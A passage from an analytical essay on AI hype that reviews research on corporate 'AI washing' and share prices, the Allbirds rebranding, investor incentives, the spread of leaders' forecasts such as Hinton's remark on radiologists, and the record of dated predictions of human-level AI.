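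Résumés are an imperfect record because employees write their own job descriptions and may add "AI" when it becomes fashionable, and because a company can retrain its existing programmers without hiring anyone. The comparison is still fair, since the filter on company talk keeps only claims that the company's own staff are doing AI work now.

Li left out information and technology companies to study firms that use AI in another business rather than firms that sell it. The results therefore apply to companies such as manufacturers and retailers, not to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The method would not suit those labs anyway, because they plainly employ AI specialists and the doubtful claims are about what their systems will be able to do and when.

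### Does hiring follow the talk?

Companies that talk more about AI employ more AI specialists over the next two years. But large, rich companies tend to do more of both, so this doesn't show that a company that starts talking about AI will start hiring. Li therefore compared each company with itself and found no growth in its AI workforce after quarters when it had talked about AI more than usual. The estimates for each of the following eight quarters are within 0.005 standard deviations of zero, and none is statistically significant.

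Before 2019, executives' talk about AI predicted a company's later AI workforce at six of the eight intervals that Li tested. After 2019, it did so at none of them. One explanation is that executives began to mention AI because investors wanted to hear about it. Another is that AI specialists became harder to recruit, so companies with honest plans failed to carry them out. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

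### What talk does for the share price

Li then looked at how each company's shares did relative to the market. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of one standard deviation more talk or more AI staff. It separates companies with no AI staff in the following year from those with some. The figures for talk without staff combine two of Li's estimates.

| Period around or after the results | Talk, with some AI staff | Talk, with no AI staff | More AI staff |
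|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | +0.25 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| 180 trading days | +0.87 | −0.01 | +5.4 |
| 270 trading days | +1.47 | −0.57 | +24.2 |
| 360 trading days | +1.39 | −1.16 | +25.2 |

The three-day gain is small but reliable. The paper's text gives it as 0.25 of a "basis point" (a hundredth of a percentage point), but the estimates beside it make sense only as percentage points. A gain of 0.25 percentage points adds $25 million to the value of a $10 billion company. AI staff made no reliable difference over three days but a very large one over a year or more.

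Li concludes that talk raises the share price only briefly and that lasting gains require real investment. The estimates are somewhat more favorable to companies that talk, since those with some AI staff kept their small gain. The gap between them and the companies with no AI staff is statistically reliable only at 270 and 360 days, and only after adjusting for size, profits and other traits. Li reports no test of whether the final loss of 1.2 points differs from zero.

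Professional investors seem to distinguish between companies that hire AI staff and companies that only talk about AI. Among 98 funds that specialise in AI companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's AI staff was associated with about 0.29 more funds holding its shares, compared with about 0.05 for the same increase in talk about AI. The gain from talk disappeared when the company did not go on to hire AI staff. General funds reacted less to talk without hiring.

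Chief executives' pay offers a clue to their motives. Li ranked them by how many dollars they would gain if their company's shares rose by 1%, then compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at companies in the top fifth, while their AI staff rose by at most 0.07 more. The two groups had followed similar trends over the year before the release, which makes it more likely that the release caused the gap. But the executives with the most to gain tend to run highly valued companies, which may have had more reason to discuss AI. The result is consistent with deliberate promotion, but it doesn't show that any particular executive knew a claim was exaggerated.

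### Chinese companies

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, ran a similar test on about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, from 2018 to mid-2025. They too left out software and IT-service companies, along with financial firms. They counted 142 AI terms in company reports and investor presentations, then used an AI model that reads images to assess whether the slides backed up the words. A diagram of a working algorithm with performance figures lowered a company's exaggeration score, and a stock picture beside a grand description raised it. They measured real investment by combining patents, spending on software and data, and the pay of technical staff.

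Wen and Guo also found that a company's AI talk did not predict its later investment. Among companies short of finance, more AI talk was associated with slightly less investment. They classed a company as AI washing if its talk was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was below the industry's median. About 12% of their observations met both conditions.

Share prices moved more than in the United States. An increase of one standard deviation in AI talk was associated with a gain of about 1.2% over the seven days around an earnings announcement. Among companies classed as AI washing, the same increase was associated with share prices about seven percentage points lower after 180 days. Funds that trade often had bought into these companies, while long-term funds had sold. These companies had also written more than their rivals about blockchain and the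 metaverse, two earlier fashions, without later building businesses in either.

Wen and Guo's results point the same way, but they deserve less weight because the paper is less careful than it should be. Wen and Guo describe the early gain as lasting three to six months, although they measured it over seven days, and they credit Li with an estimate that does not appear in *AI Washing*.

Neither study proves that empty talk first raises a share price and then lowers it. Li compares each company with itself, which removes lasting differences such as industry and size, but not events that change both the talk and the price, such as the arrival of an ambitious new chief executive. Li also pairs each return with the previous quarter's talk, so the three-day figure doesn't capture investors' immediate reaction to it. In their main test of prices, Wen and Guo compare different companies, and those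 that exaggerate may be weaker businesses to begin with.

Both studies also classify talk as empty based on what a company did over the following year, which overlaps with the period in which they measure how its shares performed. Suppose a furniture maker announces an AI project in good faith, then loses its biggest customer. It cancels the project and its shares fall. Both studies would count this as a company punished for empty talk, even though losing the customer caused both the cancellation and the fall in its shares.

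To better test whether talk causes the later fall in share price, Wen and Guo predicted each company's talk from that of companies in other industries in the same province. If executives copy their neighbours, the predicted talk does not depend on the company's own prospects. The estimated fall was larger with this method. But the method fails if a provincial boom or subsidy affects both the talk and the share prices of companies across the province, which is quite possible.

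Exaggeration may also have made borrowing cheaper in China. In *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified companies that wrote more about AI than their patents would predict. These companies had paid less for their debt than others. After the government's 2021 Five-Year Plan put AI first among its priorities in frontier technology, their borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to other companies, against an average cost of 1.69%. Xu and colleagues think the plan gave lenders a reason to check AI claims against patents.

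The companies with the most excess talk were also more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and to break regulations later. This supports the view that they were exaggerating, though some may use AI without patenting anything. After 2021, the group still paid slightly less for debt on average, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

### A shoe company becomes an AI company

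Allbirds made wool trainers that were once popular in Silicon Valley. It went public in 2021 at a value of $4.1 billion, then declined, and in early 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million. On 15 April 2026 it announced that it would become an AI company called NewBird AI. It planned to rent out graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, and had secured $50 million to start. Wahba (2026) points out in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that the company had never sold an AI product and had no experience of buying such chips or running data centres.

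According to The Washington Times (2026), Allbirds shares went from under $3 to above $17 that day. Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026) reports that they closed up 582%. Wahba compares Allbirds to Long Island Iced Tea, a small drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain during the cryptocurrency boom. Its shares rose 500%, and the Nasdaq exchange removed them within months.

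*Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Allbirds gain disappeared within weeks. In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run Denmark's national AI supercomputer centre. It also doubled its financing to $100 million. The shares rose by more than 50% that morning before falling back, although the company still had no customers or data centres. They traded at about $2.50 to $2.80 in late August, according to Stock Analysis' *Smartbird, Inc (BIRD)*, and closed at $2.14 on 28 October.

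The price alone overstates the shareholders' losses, because the company planned to pay them a special dividend from the sale of the shoe business. But even the full $39 million came to less than $5 a share, so someone who bought at $17 in April would still have lost more than half the money.

The company did better than those buyers. In the spring it warned of substantial doubt that it could stay in business, but it withdrew the warning in its August filing, quoted in Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*. Between April and June it had cut costs and received money from the shoe sale, notes that lenders could convert into shares, and new shares sold on the market. Part of that money came from investors paying for an AI business that did not yet exist.

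Allbirds is an extreme case. At under $3 a share, the whole company was worth perhaps $25 million, so a modest number of eager buyers could multiply its share price in a way they never could at Microsoft. It had also announced a change of business and a loan, which is a bigger step than using three extra AI terms in an earnings call. The case shows how high a bare promise can lift a share price, but Li's quarter of a percentage point is the better guide to the effect of ordinary AI talk.

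### Why venture investors like large promises

Young AI companies usually have no publicly traded shares, so they raise money from venture capitalists, who invest on behalf of pension funds, universities and wealthy families. Most start-ups fail or roughly return the investment, and a few return it many times over. Investors rely on those few to cover their losses on the others, which is possible because they can lose only their original stake, while their gains have no upper limit.

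Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups and hopes to turn its $100 million into $300 million within ten years. Twelve fail and seven double the investment, which brings in $70 million. The last one has to bring in $230 million, or 46 times what the fund put into it. Nobody knows in advance which one that will be, so the fund has to ask whether each applicant could conceivably grow that much.

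One founder has a sound plan that will almost certainly double the investment. Another has a 5% chance of multiplying it by 60 and will otherwise lose it all. The second plan returns three times the investment on average and the first only twice, so a fund with many investments does better with the second. There is a 36% chance that 20 such companies would all fail, but investors who spread their money over several funds can accept that risk. The founder with the modest plan therefore gets no money, even though both founders told the truth.

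The investor's decision depends on a small probability that nobody can check. If the second founder's real chance of success is 2%, the average return after ten years is only 1.2 times the stake, a poor investment. It would be hard to detect the error even from the results of a whole portfolio, since twenty companies with a 2% chance each would all fail about two thirds of the time, and twenty with a 5% chance would all fail about a third of the time. A founder who sincerely but wrongly believes the chance is 5% can therefore raise money that a well-calibrated founder, who says 2%, cannot.

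Investors protect themselves against exaggerated claims by questioning customers, taking seats on the board and releasing money in stages, so that a founder has to show progress before the next payment. Once they have invested, however, they also benefit from publicity. If the next investor pays a higher price, their own stake gains value on paper, and they can point to that gain when they raise their next fund.

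### What the AI labs need

The leading labs have the same reasons to promise a great deal, and they need far more money. They must pay for chips, data centres and electricity before they know how well the next system will work or what customers will pay for it. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year, and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue. A company in that position has to persuade others that its revenue will grow enormously.

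Labs also attract researchers by paying them partly in shares, and an offer is worth more when the company's value is rising. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Employees who can sell shares gain from public optimism about their company, even if they doubt the forecasts.

Personal wealth is a less certain motive for AI company leaders. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). But leaders who want no money for themselves still have to raise it for their companies, so they are still under pressure to make bold promises.

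Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls it the largest on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Hype is not needed to explain a price like that, because these companies have customers. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, it reported annualized revenue of $14 billion, which had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Growth at that pace would have multiplied revenue by more than five in the nine months before the flotation, while the company's value rose by a factor of 4.6. If the pace held, investors in November were paying less for each dollar of revenue than investors in February.

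People who pay for an AI system every month can judge it by using it, which was impossible with the data centres that Allbirds had not built. If a lab's claims about its current products were empty, customers would leave and its revenue would fall.

Revenue doesn't explain the whole valuation, though. Investors in a mature company often pay around 20 times its annual profit. At that rate, a value of $1.75 trillion requires a profit of nearly $90 billion a year, so buyers were counting on years of further growth. Tesla's value has also long rested partly on its promises of self-driving cars. Confident executives have the most influence over forecasts of such growth, because present customers can't check them.

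Li's method can't measure that influence on the leading labs, because it needs hundreds of companies and there are only a handful of such labs. Early trading in Anthropic's shares does show how much the price depends on expectations. Terrats (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares fell below $83 within a week of the flotation. By 4 December they had risen about 45% from that price, to roughly $120. The company's business cannot have grown by nearly half in under two weeks, so most of the rise came from investors changing their minds about its future.

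## How do leaders' statements shape what others expect and do?

Investors are only one audience for a bold forecast. Journalists quote it, rival companies plan around it, politicians repeat it in speeches, and students and employers may change their plans because of it. People often change the forecast as they repeat it. They can drop its conditions or turn a claim about what a machine can do into a claim about who will lose their job.

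### From a post to a policy speech

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) followed this process for ChatGPT from November 2022 to August 2024. He collected the web pages of six leading chatbots, including earlier versions saved by the Internet Archive, and public statements by 17 prominent figures, among them investors, academics and the heads of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. He chose 86 New York Times articles by hand from 866 search results. He read all this material for recurring metaphors and stories.

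OpenAI shaped the first impression of ChatGPT with a page that invited people to "Ask me anything!", although the first version could not look anything up and often gave false answers. Well-known figures then made the product sound historic. Elon Musk wrote within days of the release that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI", and Bill Gates compared AI to mobile phones and the internet. The New York Times added drama when its columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot urged him to leave his wife, and its headlines described an "arms race" between companies. Bareis found that this metaphor came more from the newspaper than from the executives. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, told the paper he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race".

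Bareis's study is one scholar's reading of one newspaper, and it doesn't measure what readers believed. He also describes the promoters as indifferent to the truth, which can't be proved from their public statements alone. He can't separate the effect of those statements from the effect of ChatGPT itself, which had 100 million users by February 2023. Many of them would have discussed it whatever Musk wrote.

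Claims can also change meaning between speaker and reader because many AI terms have both a technical and an everyday sense. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give the example of "hallucination". Researchers use the word for a false statement that a language model produces while predicting likely words, but most readers think of a mind seeing things that aren't there. So a headline about an executive's claim that models hallucinate less than humans sounds like a comparison of minds. A speaker can benefit from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and add that it can happen without intent to deceive. They rely on examples and did not test how readers understand the words. Some of these terms also become less misleading as AI systems improve.

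Journalists' choice of sources matters too. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 British news articles about AI from the first eight months of 2018. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's products, initiatives or announcements. Industry therefore already led the coverage before ChatGPT, but the study doesn't measure how much it leads now.

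Company leaders feel pressure to respond to their rivals. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher then at Google, said that Google "can't just let Bing take over". Google was like a carmaker that doubts fuel cells but is afraid to ignore them, except that it was responding to a working product, which is a better reason to act than a forecast.

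Politicians have repeated such claims almost word for word. In a 2023 speech to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI" signed by AI researchers and public figures. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that the Commission had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Scientists and campaigners accused her of hyping AI. Some heads of AI companies were forecasting the same date, although Bareis doesn't trace hers to any of them.

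### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made one of the best-known forecasts about AI and jobs. He helped develop neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In November 2016, he told a machine learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans, and Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (training large neural networks on many examples) would do better than they did within five years, or ten at most. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

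The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage with Hinton, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. Looking back, he separates Hinton's forecast, that AI would read scans better than people, from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was qualified to make the forecast, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals are paid and who is liable for a mistake, which were outside his expertise.

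People in several countries still repeat the remark ten years later. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site 快科技 recalled it in a report on a new medical imaging model from Alibaba (*诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*, 2026). *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) mentions it alongside a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images. Others shorten the remark to a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete within a decade. Hinton did not say exactly that, but his advice and the coyote joke invited the interpretation.

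### Did students turn away?

In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (2020), Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools. Of these, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology, and 27% said it did not. Sit and colleagues blame the press and prominent figures in computing and venture capital for spreading the idea that radiologists would soon be unnecessary. But they asked students about AI, not about Hinton or any other speaker, so the survey can't confirm that explanation. Students who had been taught about AI were more willing to consider radiology. The teaching may have reassured them, or students who already liked radiology may have sought it out.

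Surveys elsewhere found smaller effects. *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence* reports roughly 28% for the same question. In a Canadian survey that Sit and colleagues cite, AI discouraged one in six students interested in radiology from applying.

Seng, Breit and colleagues (2025), in *Counting coins in the dark*, surveyed 1,184 students in Germany, Switzerland and Austria in January 2024. A third named AI as a reason against choosing radiology, and 62% named the lack of contact with patients. Seng and colleagues conclude that AI had discouraged a third of the students. But they asked what leads "medical students" in general to avoid the speciality, so a student who planned to become a radiologist could still have chosen AI. Only about 1.7% of the students enrolled at the universities replied.

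Applications for training are better evidence because they show what students did. In the United States, interest in radiology fell between 2013 and 2015, before Hinton spoke. It recovered in 2016 and 2017, apparently because the job market improved, according to research described in AuntMinnie's *Online forums rebound as interest in radiology heats up*. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for training places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018 and then followed no consistent trend. Competition might have risen faster without Hinton's remark, but these figures don't show students turning away from radiology. A trainee who wrote about the remark in The New Republic in 2024 was at university when Hinton made it, and went into radiology anyway.

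Radiology did later attract fewer applicants, with 15.5% fewer for the 2026 intake than at the 2023 peak, according to APDR, the American association of radiology programme directors. Applications to all specialities fell by only about 2% over the same period. The decline followed the release of ChatGPT, so fear of AI may have contributed. But radiology was also unusually hard to enter in 2023. An estimate in Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) puts the success rate at 67% that year and 81% two years later, so some students may have applied elsewhere to improve their chances. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that American programmes offered 1,478 radiology places in 2026, 5% more than the year before.

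### Radiologists ten years later

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 in one survey. Gans quotes a different estimate of $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was nearer 10%.

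Radiologists in 2026 use AI systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some systems also draft a preliminary interpretation (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*). But Gans (2025), drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explained that most of these tools answered only one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a small part of a day's scans. General-purpose models like Alibaba's may remove that limit.

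Even with better tools, two obstacles to replacing radiologists would remain. First, radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting scans. They also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach, and some perform procedures. Second, American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Cheaper and faster imaging has also increased demand, and radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

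The Chinese company iKang, where the obstacles were smaller, cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about eight million images a year, according to *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026). iKang runs more than 150 health check-up centres, each of which used to employ two or three radiologists, who mainly read scans. The company began testing AI in 2021 and extended it to every centre in 2025. The AI now marks suspicious areas on each scan, and a radiologist, usually at one of 16 regional offices, then reads the whole image.

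iKang estimates that AI halved reading time. That alone would have reduced the need from 400 radiologists to about 200, so the move to regional offices and other changes, such as bonuses for extra reading, probably account for the remaining cuts. The company says complaints fell by about half and the AI read scans about as well as its most senior radiologists. Gong and colleagues relied on the company's figures, and check-ups of mostly healthy people are simpler than hospital work. But iKang's experience weakens the common claim that radiology proves AI will not replace people, because reading scans was nearly the whole job there, and the company kept the experienced readers and let most of the others go.

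Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI to become more efficient. That is a fair account of his forecast, which has come partly true, though late. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists. American radiology training often takes five or six years, so a student who followed that advice in 2016 would have missed the chance to enter the field during a shortage.

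Technology leaders now cite radiology to reassure people about AI and jobs. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that those who predicted the end of radiology confused reading scans with the whole job. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, has also cited radiology as a job that AI changed but did not replace. They are right about American radiology so far, but payment rules and growing demand have protected radiologists, so their experience is weak evidence about jobs without those protections.

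### Does the public share leaders' expectations?

Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who replied, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The public seems to accept what it can check and discount the forecasts, or perhaps it has never heard the forecasts. Participants in the weight-guessing experiment followed a confident adviser they could not check, but unlike the public, they heard no critics.

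A single poll can't show whether leaders have changed people's minds. If 10% of the public had expected such a discovery a few years ago, 39% would be a large increase, but news of real progress alone could have caused it. Anthropic's employees also know more about unreleased systems than the public does, and they gain if others share their optimism.

Even if leaders have convinced the public that AI is powerful, they have not convinced most people to want more of it sooner. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly.

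To isolate the effect of one statement, researchers have to compare people who heard it with similar people who didn't. They could show Hinton's remark to a randomly chosen half of a group of medical students, then ask all of them about their career plans. None of the student surveys did this. Researchers can also compare share prices just before and just after a statement, because prices reflect what investors thought at each point.

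One clear example concerns quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster. In January 2025, Huang told analysts that very useful ones were probably 15 to 30 years away. The next day, shares in the quantum companies Rigetti and IonQ fell by about 45% and 39%, while the wider American market barely moved. No other news that day explains losses that large, so Huang's remark probably caused most of the fall. Prices had soared in the preceding months, which left them vulnerable to any doubt. In March he said publicly that he had been wrong. The case shows that an AI executive's guess can change what investors expect, but not how much a forecast changes the plans of a student or a minister.

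### Did AI cause the layoffs?

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Snap and Block, two American technology companies, cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. A company has an incentive to say this even when the real cause is falling sales or earlier overhiring, because investors may punish a company that admits to weak demand and reward one that seems to be modernising. But a company that really is replacing people with AI may hide it to avoid public anger.

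A company's own explanations for job cuts can conflict. When Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its memo to staff emphasised how AI was changing business, and many readers concluded that AI had caused the cuts. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and attributed them to the company's culture. Outsiders could not tell from either statement which jobs AI had made unnecessary.

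If AI did replace the workers in such a case, the company should have been using it by the time of the cuts, and it should be doing their tasks. The company should also produce as much as before without quietly hiring replacements or sending the work to contractors. iKang meets most of these conditions, since it had AI reading the scans and the number of images stayed the same. Few outsiders can get such details about a large software company, where output is harder to count than scans.

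AI can cause layoffs without doing anyone's work. A company may cut its payroll to pay for data centres, or because its managers expect AI to be able to do the work soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI threatens entry-level office jobs. An employer who believes him may stop hiring junior staff before any system can replace them. The forecast then leads to fewer jobs even if it is wrong, and the cuts look like evidence that it was right.

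## How have dated forecasts of human-level AI turned out?

Employers may stop hiring because of a forecast, so it matters how often such forecasts have come true. This is hard to count because a forecast can't be scored without a date, a test of whether the event happened, and a stated probability. "Machines will soon outthink us" has none of these. "A computer will be world chess champion by 1967" has a date and a clear test, but no probability. Even with a probability, a single miss doesn't prove overconfidence, just as one dry day doesn't discredit a weather forecaster who said rain was likely.

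Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes an attempt to score old forecasting exercises that looked at least a decade ahead. The attempt yielded little because many forecasts were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with.

### What the tallies leave out

Several websites now track whether AI predictions come true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 claims that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. Every entry cites a later assessment, but the compilers admit that some of their gradings are doubtful. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a range of probabilities, and the list grades only the early end. Because the list includes only failed claims, it can't show whether forecasters were wrong 44 times out of 50 or 44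 times out of 5,000.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only forecasts that failed or are still open. It also counts hedged forecasts as false. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. A person who puts the chance at 55% could say the same, and should expect nearly half of such forecasts to fail.

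AI Forecast Ledger (2026) counts hits as well as misses. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and four were misses. The one hit was a forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The success rate so far is 20%, but with only five forecasts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72% even if they had been drawn at random. They were not, because the site tracks "the loudest public predictions" and forecasts with short deadlines settle first, so the early results tend to come from the boldest forecasters. The misses include Hinton's remark about radiologists, which the site judges by the number of radiologists, although Hinton says he meant only the reading of scans.

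The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, comes closer to a fair count. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades all of them, not only the failures. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. But the report chooses what to predict and looks only one year ahead, so its 48% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI.

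### The pioneers in their own words

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America. He had written it with Allen Newell, with whom he had built a program that found proofs in mathematics. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the text. Conversable Economist (2020) reprints its four predictions for the next ten years:

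- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The second has also come true. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. That was 59 years after the deadline, though AI had proved lesser theorems earlier. The music prediction has no clear test, since Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to agree. Psychology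 mostly did not develop as they predicted.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's boldest claim was that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They said only that this would happen "in a visible future", so the claim can't be checked against a deadline.

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous early forecasts to their original sources and found that writers often exaggerate them. The best known is Simon's statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Most people date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He was distinguishing what machines could do from what they could do economically. His economic forecast was therefore modest, but his technical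 one was wrong, since no machine of 1980 or 1985 could do every kind of work that a man could.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the forecast failed in 1997. In a 1970 Life magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied the quotation at the time and later called it made up. The article has other errors, including the name "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists the quotation among Minsky's failures.

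In 1962, Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved 16 years later in eight years.

These men were not typical of their field. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, of whom 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly thought it would take longer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also cautious, writing in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Histories quote Simon and Minsky more often because their forecasts were more startling.

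### Is AI always twenty years away?

People have long joked that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked this against 95 dated forecasts made since 1950 and found that a little over a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That range is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem important, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the idea that people tend to predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

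Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same forecasts, came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that a column recording how each person had arrived at a date was misread as showing who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When the forecasters were sorted by occupation, 54% of those who worked specifically on AGI predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

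The correction shows that the groups disagreed, but not which group was more accurate, because most of the dates had not yet arrived. Fifteen forecasts had failed by 2012, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala think expertise helps little in forecasting AGI because experts get no feedback. Doctors learn whether their patients recover, but forecasters can't learn how far off their guesses were until AGI arrives.

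Published dates also tend to be early because of who publishes them. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has a reason to write a book about it, while someone who expects it in a century may not bother. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that dates in public statements are earlier than those in surveys by less than a decade. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to enter the field. In Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University says that researchers who think present methods will be very powerful are more likely to join firms that are betting on them. So an executive can be sincere and still belong to a group whose forecasts tend to be early.

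Forecast dates sometimes move closer. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from a similar survey the year before.

### What today's leaders have forecast

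Heads of AI companies now give much nearer dates than most of the forecasters Armstrong and Sotala studied, so people can check their forecasts sooner. The table shows whether five of these forecasts have a date, a test and a stated confidence.

| Speaker | What would arrive | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 | "Probably" |
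| Musk, August 2026 | AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level | By the end of 2027 | None given |
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence, not defined | In "a few thousand days" | "Possible" |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI", defined in detail | In one to two years, or the next few | "Decent chance", or "very strong chance" |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | By the end of the decade | 50% |

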